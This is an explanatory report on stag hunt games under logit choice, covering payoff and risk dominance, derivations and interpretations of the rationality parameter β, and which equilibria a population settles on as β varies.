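# Stag hunts under logit learning: how noisy, unequal rationality affects which outcome a population settles on

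## What is a stag hunt, and why can a group settle on the worse outcome?

A stag hunt is a game in which everyone does best if all join a risky common effort, but each person can instead take a safe option that pays whether or not the others join. Game theorists use it to study how people who all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. The name goes back to the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau pictured early humans hunting a deer together. Each man knew he had to keep his position, but if a hare passed within reach, he went after it and worried little about costing his companions their prey. Rousseau blamed a lack of foresight, writing that people at that stage "did not even dream about tomorrow". In the modern game, players can fail to cooperate even when they have full foresight.

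Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, credit the philosopher David Lewis with naming the game in 1969. Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's examples of two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a shared meadow. In both cases, either man wastes his effort if the other does nothing.

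Bank runs have a similar form, since leaving money in a bank is sensible as long as other depositors do the same. Dybvig (2022), in *Multiple Equilibria*, describes having more than one equilibrium as an important feature of the banking model he and Douglas Diamond published in 1983. Depositors took over $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Panic was only part of the cause, as the Federal Reserve also found critical deficiencies in the bank's risk management. Chinese footbinding is a slower case. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that parents bound their daughters' feet because they expected other families to require it of a bride, and that the custom collapsed once parents pledged together neither to bind daughters nor to let sons marry bound women. In rural Tinghsien, the share of women with bound feet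 fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to zero in 1919.

### The game in numbers

Two people choose at the same time between stag and hare. Each earns one of four amounts:

| Your action | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| Hare | c = 3 | d = 2 |

The letters cover any stag hunt in which a > c ≥ d > b. The figures are a running example, which *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) uses to explain how theorists choose between equilibria. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter always eats, and eats a little better when the other person hunts stag and leaves the hares alone. In Skyrms's version, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other person does. This difference matters for whether talking can help.

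A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium because each player earns 4 and would earn 3 by switching to hare. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium because each earns 2 and would earn 0 by switching to stag. One of each is not an equilibrium because the stag hunter earns 0 and would earn 2 by switching to hare.

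There is one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the other person hunts stag with probability x. Stag then earns 4x on average, and hare earns 3x + 2(1 − x), which comes to 2 + x. The difference is the payoff advantage of stag:

4x − (2 + x) = 3x − 2

This is zero at x = 2/3. If each player hunts stag with probability 2/3, both are indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain by doing anything else.

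The same arithmetic works for a large group whose members meet at random, with x as the share who hunt stag. Two thirds is then the threshold, the share above which stag is the better choice. It is a demanding one. In a group where 60 per cent hunt stag, stag hunters average 2.4 and hare hunters 2.6, so every stag hunter has a reason to give up even though most people are cooperating. For any stag hunt the threshold is

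(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

where a − c is what a person loses by leaving an all-stag group (here 1) and d − b is what a person loses by leaving an all-hare group (here 2). The threshold is high in the running game because leaving hare costs twice as much as leaving stag.

The first people to hunt stag lower the group's average payoff as well as their own. Weighting the two payoffs by the shares who earn them gives an average of 3x² − x + 2, where x is the share of stag hunters. The average is 4 when everyone hunts stag and 2 when everyone hunts hare, but it is below 2 when x is between zero and one third.

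### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation fails for a different reason in the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's version, cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 2. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more, whatever share of the others cooperate. Even someone certain that everyone else will cooperate gains by defecting, so full cooperation would start to break down as soon as a group reached it. In a stag hunt, someone with the same certainty would cooperate too. Once everyone hunts stag, no one gains by switching, but doubt about each other keeps people from reaching that outcome.

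Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that the same pair play repeatedly, with a 0.6 chance of another round each time. Each player chooses between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. In total, trigger earns 7.5 against trigger and 4 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 7 against trigger and 5 against itself. This is a stag hunt because each strategy is the best reply to itself. If a share x of the population plays trigger, its payoff advantage is 1.5x − 1, half that of stag in the running example, so the threshold is also two thirds.

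### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two standards for comparing equilibria. The standards conflict in this report's running example.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. Each player gets 4 in all-stag and 2 in all-hare, so all-stag is payoff-dominant.

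Risk dominance concerns how much doubt about the other player an equilibrium can withstand. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, stag earns 2 and hare earns 2.5, so all-hare is risk-dominant. Van Damme plots each player's probability of hunting stag along one side of a square. Stag is the best reply for both players in a corner covering 1/9 of the square, and hare is in a corner covering 4/9.

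A more timid person might consider only the worst case and choose the maximin action, the one whose worst payoff is highest. Here that is hare, whose worst payoff is 2, compared with 0 for stag. All-hare is also risk-dominant in this game, but the two criteria can disagree. If a joint stag hunt paid 6 instead of 4, the threshold would drop to 2/5 and all-stag would become risk-dominant, but hare would still be the maximin action.

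The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a changing group ends up there. Suppose people occasionally switch to whichever action currently has the higher payoff. The group then ends up at all-hare if less than two thirds of it starts out hunting stag, and at all-stag if more than two thirds does, so the basin of all-hare covers two thirds of the range. In games of this kind, the equilibrium with the larger basin is the risk-dominant one. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) defines hare as risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half.

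The conflict between the two standards can be arbitrarily large. Adding 10 to each person's payoff whenever the other hunts stag, regardless of the person's own action, raises the payoff from a joint stag hunt to 14 and leaves the payoff from a joint hare hunt at 2. The payoff advantage of stag is still 3x − 2, so all-hare is still risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten made this an axiom of risk dominance, requiring that two games with the same best replies have the same risk-dominant equilibrium. A bigger payoff from a joint stag hunt may give no individual any further reason to hunt stag, because someone who decides by comparing the payoffs of the two actions responds only to 3x − 2.

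### Why reasoning alone does not settle the choice

Gold and Colman explain why it is circular to argue that intelligent hunters will choose stag because all-stag is best for everyone. Stag is the better action only for a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag, and the other has a reason to hunt stag only if he expects it of the first. The standard assumptions about rational players don't give either hunter an initial reason to expect stag from the other.

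The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand would not solve this problem. In the running game, a person who plans to hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises his own payoff from 2 to 3. He would promise to hunt stag whatever he meant to do, so the promise carries no information. The argument depends on that extra unit. In Skyrms's version, hare yields 3 regardless, so a hare hunter has no motive to mislead anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, found experimental support for Aumann's distinction, since agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one action from their opponent. The success of the footbinding pledges is compatible with Aumann's argument because those parents offered more than a promise. Families who kept their sons for unbound brides were changing the marriage prospects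 that had made binding the safe choice.

Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in their book but still ranked payoff dominance first. They accepted that players might not reach the better equilibrium even if they could communicate freely. They wrote that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality has to build it into their concept of rationality from the beginning. Van Damme found their case "not fully convincing", and Gold and Colman object that adding an axiom gives no insight into the behaviour it is meant to explain. Aumann eventually changed Harsanyi's mind. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used this to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and took the most probable one as the solution. Van Damme describes the new theory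 as a search for the least risky equilibrium that does not compare the equilibria's payoffs.

Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance also gives a reason to choose hare. It starts with two players who know that the outcome will be either all-stag or all-hare, but not which. Each supposes that the other assigns some probability to all-stag, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other will hunt stag only if that value is above 2/3, so each player sees a one-third chance of meeting a stag hunter. That is well below the 2/3 needed to justify hunting stag, so both choose hare.

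van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reach risk dominance by another route, with players who observe the payoffs slightly inaccurately. In van Damme's illustration, hare pays h against hare and h + 1 against stag, and h can lie anywhere from −1 to 4. The running game is the case h = 2. Each player sees h with a small private error. If h is above 3, hare is better whatever the other does, and if h is below 0, stag is. Now take a player who sees a value just under 3. The opponent may well have seen one just over 3 and be certain to hunt hare, which makes hare the better choice here too. The same step then applies to slightly lower values, and so on down to h = 3/2, where it meets the matching argument for stag coming up from below. At h = 2, then, both players hunt hare, even if both are nearly sure that all-stag would pay them more. The error can be as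 small as one likes. The weak point is the amount of reasoning involved, because each player has to follow a long chain of guesses about what the other guesses, and rely on the other to do the same.

Gold and Colman defend choosing stag by appealing to "team reasoning", in which a player asks what we should do and then does his or her part. Two players who reason this way, and know that the other does too, choose stag. But each must still be confident that the other is using team reasoning. Gold and Colman see large and "probably insuperable" problems in trying to prove that a rational person must use it.

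These arguments also leave out how a group already at one equilibrium could get to the other. Skyrms points out that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her beliefs about the rest, and that game theory based on rational choice explains little about how or why that happens. He instead uses an approach he traces to Hume, in which people play many times, adjust to what they meet, and slowly form conventions. If they only ever switched to the action with the higher current payoff, the group's history would determine the outcome, and a group of hare hunters would hunt hare forever. But if people sometimes pick the worse action, enough such choices close together can move the group across the threshold in either direction. How often that happens depends on how the chance of picking the worse action varies with the payoff lost by picking it.

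## What is logit choice, and what does its rationality parameter measure?

Logit choice is a rule under which people usually take the action with the higher payoff but sometimes take another, and do so less often the more it costs them. Each action gets a weight equal to the exponential of β times its payoff. The chance of choosing an action is its share of the total weight:

P(i) = exp(βπᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βπⱼ)

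Here πᵢ is the expected payoff of action i, the sum runs over all the available actions, and β is the rationality parameter, which can be zero or any positive number. When stag and hare are the only actions, the odds depend only on the payoff advantage of stag. In the running game this is 3x − 2, where x is the share of the others who hunt stag:

P(stag) / P(hare) = exp(β(3x − 2))

P(stag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 2)))

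| Share of others hunting stag | Payoff advantage of stag | Chance of stag, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 50% | 11.9% | 0.0045% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 37.8% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

At β = 0, people ignore payoffs and choose either action with equal probability. As β grows, their choices approach the best reply. At β = 1 they are still quite erratic, and more than a quarter of hunters would choose hare even if everyone else hunted stag. When the share of the population hunting stag is at the threshold of two thirds, both actions have the same expected payoff, so the chance of choosing stag is one half whatever β is.

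Under logit choice, only differences between payoffs matter, so adding 10 to each person's payoff whenever the other hunts stag, as in the previous section, changes nothing in the table. Some other probabilistic rules also depend on the size of the payoffs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, start from a simpler rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, which makes the chance of an action proportional to its payoff. If everyone else hunts stag, Luce's rule gives stag a chance of 4/7, or 57 per cent. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers that chance to 14/27, or 52 per cent, although the advantage of stag is still 1.

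### Hidden payoffs

One derivation of the logit formula assumes that people always choose the action they value most, but that an observer cannot see everything that affects those values. A hunter may have a sore leg, for example, or may like the taste of hare. Suppose stag is worth its payoff plus s/β and hare is worth its payoff plus h/β, where the shocks s and h are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

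Write Δ for the payoff advantage of stag. The hunter chooses stag when h is less than s + βΔ, and for a given s the chance of that is exp(−e^(−s) e^(−βΔ)). The density of s is e^(−s) exp(−e^(−s)). Averaging over s, with w standing for e^(−s), gives

P(stag) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−w(1 + e^(−βΔ))) dw = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

which is the logit formula. The economist Daniel McFadden did much to bring this approach into economics. In a survey, McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that independent shocks with a common distribution lead to the general logit formula only if that distribution is the Gumbel (he calls it the Weibull). Normally distributed shocks lead to a different formula, the probit, with a similar S-shaped curve. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the shocks should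 be Gumbel. The choice is partly one of convenience.

On this account, 1/β measures how much the hidden part of the payoff varies. The standard deviation of each shock is about 1.28/β, or 1.28 payoff units at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 5. A low β can reflect differences in taste rather than confusion, since a hunter may choose hare because he dislikes venison.

Logit choice also need not describe any one person. McFadden notes that a person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, each of whom chooses once. The 73.1 per cent in the table could mean that every hunter joins the stag hunt on 73.1 per cent of days, or that 26.9 per cent of hunters never join because they have a private liking for hare worth more than 1. Watching the same hunters for a week would distinguish these cases, but watching them for one day would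 not. The difference matters in small groups, because hunters with fixed tastes do not produce the fresh random choices that could carry a group across the threshold.

### Costly precision

The same formula comes out of a problem without hidden payoffs. Let a hunter choose the probability p of hunting stag so as to maximise

p·π(stag) + (1 − p)·π(hare) + (1/β)·H(p)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is one half. A small increase in p changes the expected payoff at the rate Δ and the entropy term at the rate −(1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). At the best p the two cancel, so ln(p/(1 − p)) = βΔ, which is the logit rule again. If everyone else hunts stag and β = 1, certain stag scores 4 and a coin toss scores 4.19. The logit probability of 0.731 scores 4.31.

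The entropy term can represent the effort of choosing precisely, rather than a taste for randomness, since a hunter has to concentrate to avoid slips. On this reading, 1/β measures how much effort it takes to choose precisely, which depends on both how steady the hunter is and how difficult the task is.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, proved that any choice rule produced by random payoff shocks with a positive density can also be produced by some cost of precision. Choice frequencies that fit the logit formula are therefore not enough to determine whether hidden tastes or costly precision produced them. The reverse does not always hold, because with four or more actions, some costs of precision produce choice rules that no such payoff shocks can produce.

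### Costly information

Matějka and McKay consider someone who does not know the payoffs but can study them before choosing. Each unit of uncertainty removed, again in terms of entropy, costs λ, and the person decides what to learn as well as how much. The cost is roughly like a fee for every yes-or-no question. They show that the best strategy is

P(i) = P⁰ᵢ exp(πᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(πⱼ/λ)

where P⁰ᵢ is the person's overall chance of choosing action i, averaged over every situation thought possible beforehand. The information cost λ takes the place of 1/β. (Goeree and his co-authors use the same letter for β itself, so a high λ means careful choice in one paper and careless choice in the other.) If the actions look alike before any study, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, leaving plain logit.

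Stag and hare look different to a hunter who knows the payoff table, since stag can pay anything from 0 to 4 and hare only from 2 to 3. Consider a hunter who is unsure only about x and thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If λ = 1, the hunter does best to learn nothing about x and always hunt hare, because exp(3x − 2) averages 0.86 over the possible shares, and looking for a chance to hunt stag is worthwhile only if that average exceeds 1. This hunter chooses hare even when everyone else hunts stag, whereas plain logit with β = 1 gives stag a 73 per cent chance in that case.

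The two rules give closer results when information is easier to get. At λ = 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5, the same hunter does look, and chooses stag 98.2 per cent of the time when everyone else hunts stag and 2.9 per cent when half of them do. The figures under plain logit are 99.3 and 7.6 per cent. Inattention justifies plain logit in this game only if the hunter's beliefs about x favour neither action. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) extends the model with another weight for how common each kind of option is, which moves choices further from plain logit.

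Here β depends heavily on the situation. The same hunter would have a higher β in a village where everyone sets out from the square than in one where people leave separately before dawn, because hunters who leave together can more easily see what the others are doing.

### Why β has units

In each derivation β multiplies a payoff, so its unit is one over the unit of payoff. If the payoffs in the running game are in dollars, β = 1 means 1 per dollar, and the same behaviour has β = 0.01 when the payoffs are in cents. A β of 0.05 from a game in cents therefore describes more responsive choices than a β of 1 from a game in dollars. If two games have payoffs in different things, such as money and food, their β values have no common scale.

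Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. With doubled payoffs and everyone else hunting stag, the advantage of stag is 2, so a hunter with β = 1 hunts stag with probability 88.1 per cent, as a hunter with β = 2 would at the original stakes. In Matějka and McKay's model, this is because people pay more attention when more is at stake. But the equivalence assumes that β stays fixed as the stakes change, which may not hold for real people. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested the prediction in games with a single, mixed equilibrium and found little support for it.

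The value of β can depend on how an analyst lists the actions. Suppose brown hares and white hares give the same payoff and the analyst counts them as separate actions. Hare then has two weights in the formula instead of one, and when everyone else hunts stag, the chance of stag at β = 1 falls from 73.1 to 57.6 per cent. If a hunter still chooses stag 73.1 per cent of the time, the analyst has to raise β to 1.69 to fit that behaviour. Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to the logit formula in 1960. Matějka and McKay's decision maker avoids this problem by ignoring an action known to be a duplicate. The problem also affects experiments. *On mu from the logistic quantal-response equilibrium* (Veszteg, 2012) shows that estimates of the noise parameter shift when strategy sets change in ways that make no difference in game theory, and proposes a correction for comparing games.

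Even when the units and actions are fixed, Goeree and his co-authors see no reason to expect a value of β that predicts well in one experiment to predict well in another with different people and payment rules. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that models of this family can fit any behaviour in any single game if the shocks may follow a suitable distribution. Goeree and colleagues answer that independent shocks with a common distribution, which are standard in applied work, rule this out because they always make the better-paying action more likely. These assumptions make the theory testable, but they don't imply that β stays the same from game to game.

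*Homogeneity Bias* interprets β as a player's degree of rationality. This shorthand is reasonable when comparing people within one game, where they face the same payoffs and have the same information. Between games, a difference in β may come from the people, the task, or the payoff units.

### Logit errors and uniform mistakes

The main alternative to the logit rule in the literature on evolving populations is the uniform-mistake rule. Under this rule, a person chooses the best reply except for a small, fixed chance of error, which doesn't depend on how much payoff the error loses. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used it in 1993, as did Peyton Young with some changes. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, presents it alongside the logit rule.

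Under a uniform error rule, a person takes the worse action with a fixed probability, say 1 per cent, so trying stag in an all-hare group is as likely as trying hare in an all-stag group. Under logit choice, an error becomes more likely as the loss from it shrinks. With β = 5, a person in an all-hare group would lose 2 by choosing stag and does so about once in 22,000 choices, while a person in an all-stag group would lose 1 by choosing hare and does so about once in 149. When 60 per cent of the others hunt stag, choosing stag loses only 0.2, and the same logit chooser makes that error 27 per cent of the time, whereas the uniform rule keeps the error rate at 1 per cent right up to the threshold where the two actions have equal payoffs.

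Doubling the payoffs has no effect on uniform mistakes, because every best reply stays the same. Under the uniform rule, two errors are always much less likely than one, so the likelihood of a change depends on how many errors it requires. Under logit choice with a high β, two errors that each lose 1 unit of payoff are about as likely as a single error that loses 2, so the likelihood depends on the total payoff lost. A move between equilibria that requires many errors can therefore be very unlikely under the uniform rule but much less so under logit choice, if the total loss is small.

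Neither rule explains where errors come from. Blume lists experimentation and changing preferences as possible sources, but considers "unmodelled bounded rationality" the most important. Logit choice has the more plausible error pattern, because people should be more careful to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoff more. Experiments can test whether their errors follow its exact exponential form.

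### Three models that use the rule

The logit formula gives one person's choice for a given x. A population model must also specify what people respond to and when they revise their choices, and three widely used models do this differently.

| | Log-linear learning | Logit dynamic | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Finite | So large that shares vary continuously | The players of the game |
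| What people respond to | The others' current actions | The current share playing each action | The others' probabilities of choosing each action |
| What the model predicts | A random path and a long-run distribution | A definite path from each starting point | A rest point, with no path towards it |

Blume (1993) introduced log-linear learning in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*. At each step, one person, drawn at random, looks at what the others are doing now and chooses an action by the logit rule. Everyone else keeps their current action. People consider only the immediate payoff, so nobody hunts stag today to encourage others to do so tomorrow.

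Suppose six of eleven hunters currently hunt stag, and β = 5. A hare hunter sees six stag hunters among the other ten, so x = 0.6 and the chance of switching to stag is 26.9 per cent. A stag hunter sees only five, so x = 0.5 and the chance of switching to hare is 92.4 per cent. After weighting by the chance that each type of hunter is drawn, the number of stag hunters rises with probability 0.12, falls with probability 0.50 and otherwise stays the same. The count keeps changing because every choice always has some chance of happening, but the share of time the group spends at each count settles down. These long-run shares are called the stationary distribution.

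The logit dynamic replaces this random movement with a differential equation for the share of stag hunters. In the running game it is

dx/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 2))) − x

The first term is the share of revising people who choose stag, and the second is the share who were hunting stag before. Each person revises once per unit of time on average. Hofbauer and Sandholm credit Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1998 work with introducing dynamics of this kind. At β = 5 and x = 6/11, the share falls at a rate of 0.41, compared with an average rate of 0.38 in the group of eleven. The rates differ because each hunter in the finite group leaves himself out when counting the others. The equation has no randomness, so two large populations that start with the same share follow the same path.

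Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, interpret the equation as the limit of one-at-a-time noisy revision as the population grows large. Blume had called this way of justifying deterministic models "ill-founded". Both views have merit, depending on the time span. A large enough population will almost certainly stay close to the equation's path over any fixed period, but a finite population will eventually have a run of unlikely choices that takes it somewhere the equation would not.

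Logit equilibrium has no time in it at all. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined the more general quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often and expect everyone else to do the same. In the logit version for the running game, the probability p of hunting stag has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 2)))

The p on the right is the probability each player expects the others to hunt stag with, and the p on the left is the probability that the player then hunts stag. At β = 1 the solution is about 0.196. If a player expects the others to hunt stag 19.6 per cent of the time, stag has a payoff advantage of −1.41, and the player hunts stag 19.6 per cent of the time.

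The solutions of this equation are exactly the rest points of the logit dynamic, with p in place of x. Log-linear learning matches the equation less closely. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, stress that people in log-linear learning respond to the actions others have taken, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they respond to the probabilities of those actions. In a very large population this difference nearly disappears, because about 19.6 per cent of people will be hunting stag. In a group of eleven, 19.6 per cent would be 2.2 people, so the group can never be exactly at the logit equilibrium, and the next person to revise may move it further away.

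## Which outcomes can a large population settle on at each level of rationality?

In a large well-mixed population whose members all have the same β, the share of stag hunters can settle only at a logit equilibrium. In the running game, these equilibria are the solutions of

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3x − 2)))

At β = 1 the only solution is the one from the previous section, where a share of 0.196 hunt stag and about four in five people hunt hare. At β = 5 there are three solutions, and in one of them more than 99 per cent hunt stag. The number of solutions rises from one to three at a β of about 3.11. Below that value a population cannot keep up stag hunting, even if everyone starts out doing it.

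### Solving for the equilibria

Under the logit rule, the chance that a reviser chooses stag is an S-shaped function of the current share of stag hunters, x. The equilibria are the points where this curve meets the diagonal, so that the chance equals the share. At β = 0 the curve is flat at one half, and the only equilibrium is x = 1/2. A higher β makes the curve steeper, but its height at the threshold, x = 2/3, stays at one half, which is below the diagonal. To the left of the threshold, the curve falls as β grows, and the equilibrium there moves towards zero. To the right, the curve rises until it touches the diagonal near x = 0.88 at β ≈ 3.11. For any higher β, it crosses the diagonal twice to the right of the threshold.

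No simple formula gives x for a given β, but the reverse is easy. At an equilibrium the odds of stag, x/(1 − x), equal exp(β(3x − 2)), so

β = ln(x/(1 − x)) / (3x − 2)

This is the level of rationality at which a given share is an equilibrium. As x falls from 1/2 towards 0, β rises from 0 to infinity, so there is one hare-leaning equilibrium at every β. Between 1/2 and 2/3 the formula gives a negative β, which means that no share in that range is ever an equilibrium. Above 2/3 the formula is positive again. It goes to infinity at both ends of the range and has a minimum in between, where its derivative is zero:

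3x − 2 = 3x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

The solution is x ≈ 0.878, which gives β ≈ 3.113. At that point the S-shaped curve's slope, 3βx(1 − x), equals 1, the slope of the diagonal.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that in every symmetric two-action coordination game with a threshold above one half, the population can't settle on a stag share between one half and the threshold. In that range hare has the higher payoff, so revisers choose stag less than half the time, which is too rarely to sustain a stag majority.

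| β | Hare equilibrium (share hunting stag) | Boundary | Stag equilibrium (share hunting stag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | none | none |
| 2 | 2.0% | none | none |
| 4 | 0.034% | 76.5% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 0.0045% | 73.5% | 99.3% |

Under the logit dynamic, the share rises wherever the curve is above the diagonal and falls wherever it is below. The hare and stag equilibria are therefore stable, and the unstable middle solution is the boundary between their basins of attraction.

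Cianfanelli and Como plot the same diagram for a game where one action pays x and the other pays 2(1 − x). The payoff difference is again 3x − 2, so their diagram also describes this stag hunt. The upper pair of equilibria vanishes once noise (1/β) exceeds about 0.32. They also prove two results for population games in general. If every switch away from an equilibrium lowers the switcher's payoff, there is a stable logit equilibrium close to it once noise is low enough. If noise is high enough, there is only one logit equilibrium, and the population reaches it from any starting point.

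The critical β of 3.11 is specific to these payoffs, and doubling them all would halve it to 1.56. It also depends strongly on the threshold. If the losses from leaving the two equilibria still add up to 3, a threshold of 0.6 lowers the critical β to 2.30, and a threshold of 0.75 raises it to 4.79. At a threshold of exactly one half it is 1.33, and the two new equilibria split off symmetrically from x = 1/2. Below one half, the hare equilibrium disappears at low β instead of the stag equilibrium. Mathematicians call the point where two equilibria merge and vanish a fold, and the point where two lines of folds meet a cusp. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, trace the mathematics to René Thom's catastrophe theory of the 1960s and 1970s, which Gérard Debreu cited but left out of his own theory of economic equilibrium.

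### Why noise raises the bar for stag

With perfectly rational players, stag takes over from any share above two thirds. With logit players, such a share does not guarantee this. Suppose 70 per cent of a population with β = 4 hunt stag. Stag yields 2.8 on average and hare 2.7, so stag is the better choice, but with an advantage of only 0.1, just 59.9 per cent of revisers choose it. The share hunting stag falls, stag loses its advantage, and almost everyone ends up hunting hare.

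For stag to persist, its payoff must exceed hare's by enough that revisers choose stag at least as often as the population already plays it. At β = 4, this requires at least 76.5 per cent of the population to be playing stag, so stag's basin covers less than a quarter of the range instead of a third. As β rises, the boundary moves back towards two thirds, and at β = 10 it is 69.4 per cent.

When the threshold is below one half, noise instead lowers the share of stag hunters needed for stag to take over. If the payoff from a joint stag hunt is 6 instead of 4, the threshold is 40 per cent, but at β = 3 a share of 36.2 per cent is enough. Random choice pulls every population towards an even split, which helps whichever action is worthwhile even when less than half the population chooses it.

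### The branch that starts from random choice

The hare equilibria form a continuous curve, called the principal branch, that starts at x = 1/2 when β = 0 and approaches x = 0 as β goes to infinity. The stag equilibria and the boundary form a second curve, shaped like a U on its side, that doesn't touch the principal branch.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed using this branch to choose between equilibria. They proved that in almost all games, the branch that starts where every action is equally likely leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. They reasoned that people new to a game estimate its payoffs badly, and that their estimates become more precise with experience. A population that began with no leaning either way and improved slowly would then follow the branch. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, reviews several experiments in which the fitted value of β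 usually rose as play went on.

In the running game, the branch leads to all-hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. Greater rationality leaves the group worse off on average than random choice. At β = 0, people choose by coin toss and earn 2.25 on average, because a quarter of pairs hunt stag together. The average falls to 1.92 as β rises to about 1.07, then recovers only to 2, the payoff when everyone hunts hare.

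The branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-action coordination game that has one. As soon as β is above zero, more than half the population on the branch plays the action that does better against an even split. That share cannot fall back to half as β rises, because the same action would still do better at an even split, so more than half would choose it. Zhang proves this for a broad family of noisy choice rules that includes logit.

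### Where the branch and risk dominance part

Theodore Turocy claimed in 2005 that this method always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Zhang points out that this is false when the two players have different payoffs. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) study such games in detail in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*.

For an example, suppose Ann and Bob want to meet but cannot talk. Meeting at the harbour is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, meeting at the station is worth 4 to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. In a game with unequal payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from leaving it. That is the station, at 16 against 10. The branch goes to the harbour:

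| Common β | Ann chooses the harbour | Bob chooses the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 53% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 73% |

When each player is equally likely to choose either place, Ann's expected payoff is 3 higher at the harbour and Bob's is 1.5 lower, so at first Ann's probability of going there rises faster than Bob's falls. Once Ann is more than 80 per cent likely to go to the harbour, Bob does better by joining her.

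The two criteria differ because the branch depends on the relative scale of the players' payoffs, while risk dominance does not. If Bob's payoffs were all ten times larger, the station would still be risk-dominant, since both products would grow by the same factor. But the branch would now lead to the station too, because Bob would respond as if his β were ten times Ann's. Anyone using the method on unequal players therefore has to justify a common scale for their payoffs.

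Zhang and Hofbauer find an exact rule for a related model, the logarithmic game, which replaces the entropy term of logit choice with the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities. If players get nothing when they miss each other, the branch leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. For Ann and Bob the sums are 4.16 for the harbour and 4 for the station, so the branch leads to the harbour in this model too. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, extend the rule to two players with any number of actions and give an example with three players where it fails. They say their analysis gives no comparable rule for logit choice.

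Even in symmetric games, the logit branch can lead away from the risk-dominant action once there are three actions. In one of Zhang's examples, the first action is the best reply whenever the opponent is at least 50 per cent likely to play it, which is a natural extension of risk dominance. Yet in a numerical calculation, the logit branch leads to the second action.

The outcome also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. The previous section described how counting brown and white hares separately changes logit choice. Suppose instead that hunters can approach the stag by three paths with the same payoffs, and the analyst counts each path as an action. At β = 0, three quarters of hunters go after the stag, which is above the threshold, so the branch leads to all-stag. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, gives a case in which duplicating one player's safe option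 moves the branch from the better equilibrium to the worse one, although nobody plays the safe option in either. He proves that if a theory's predictions vary smoothly with payoffs and never make a strictly dominated action the most likely choice, they must sometimes depend on duplicates.

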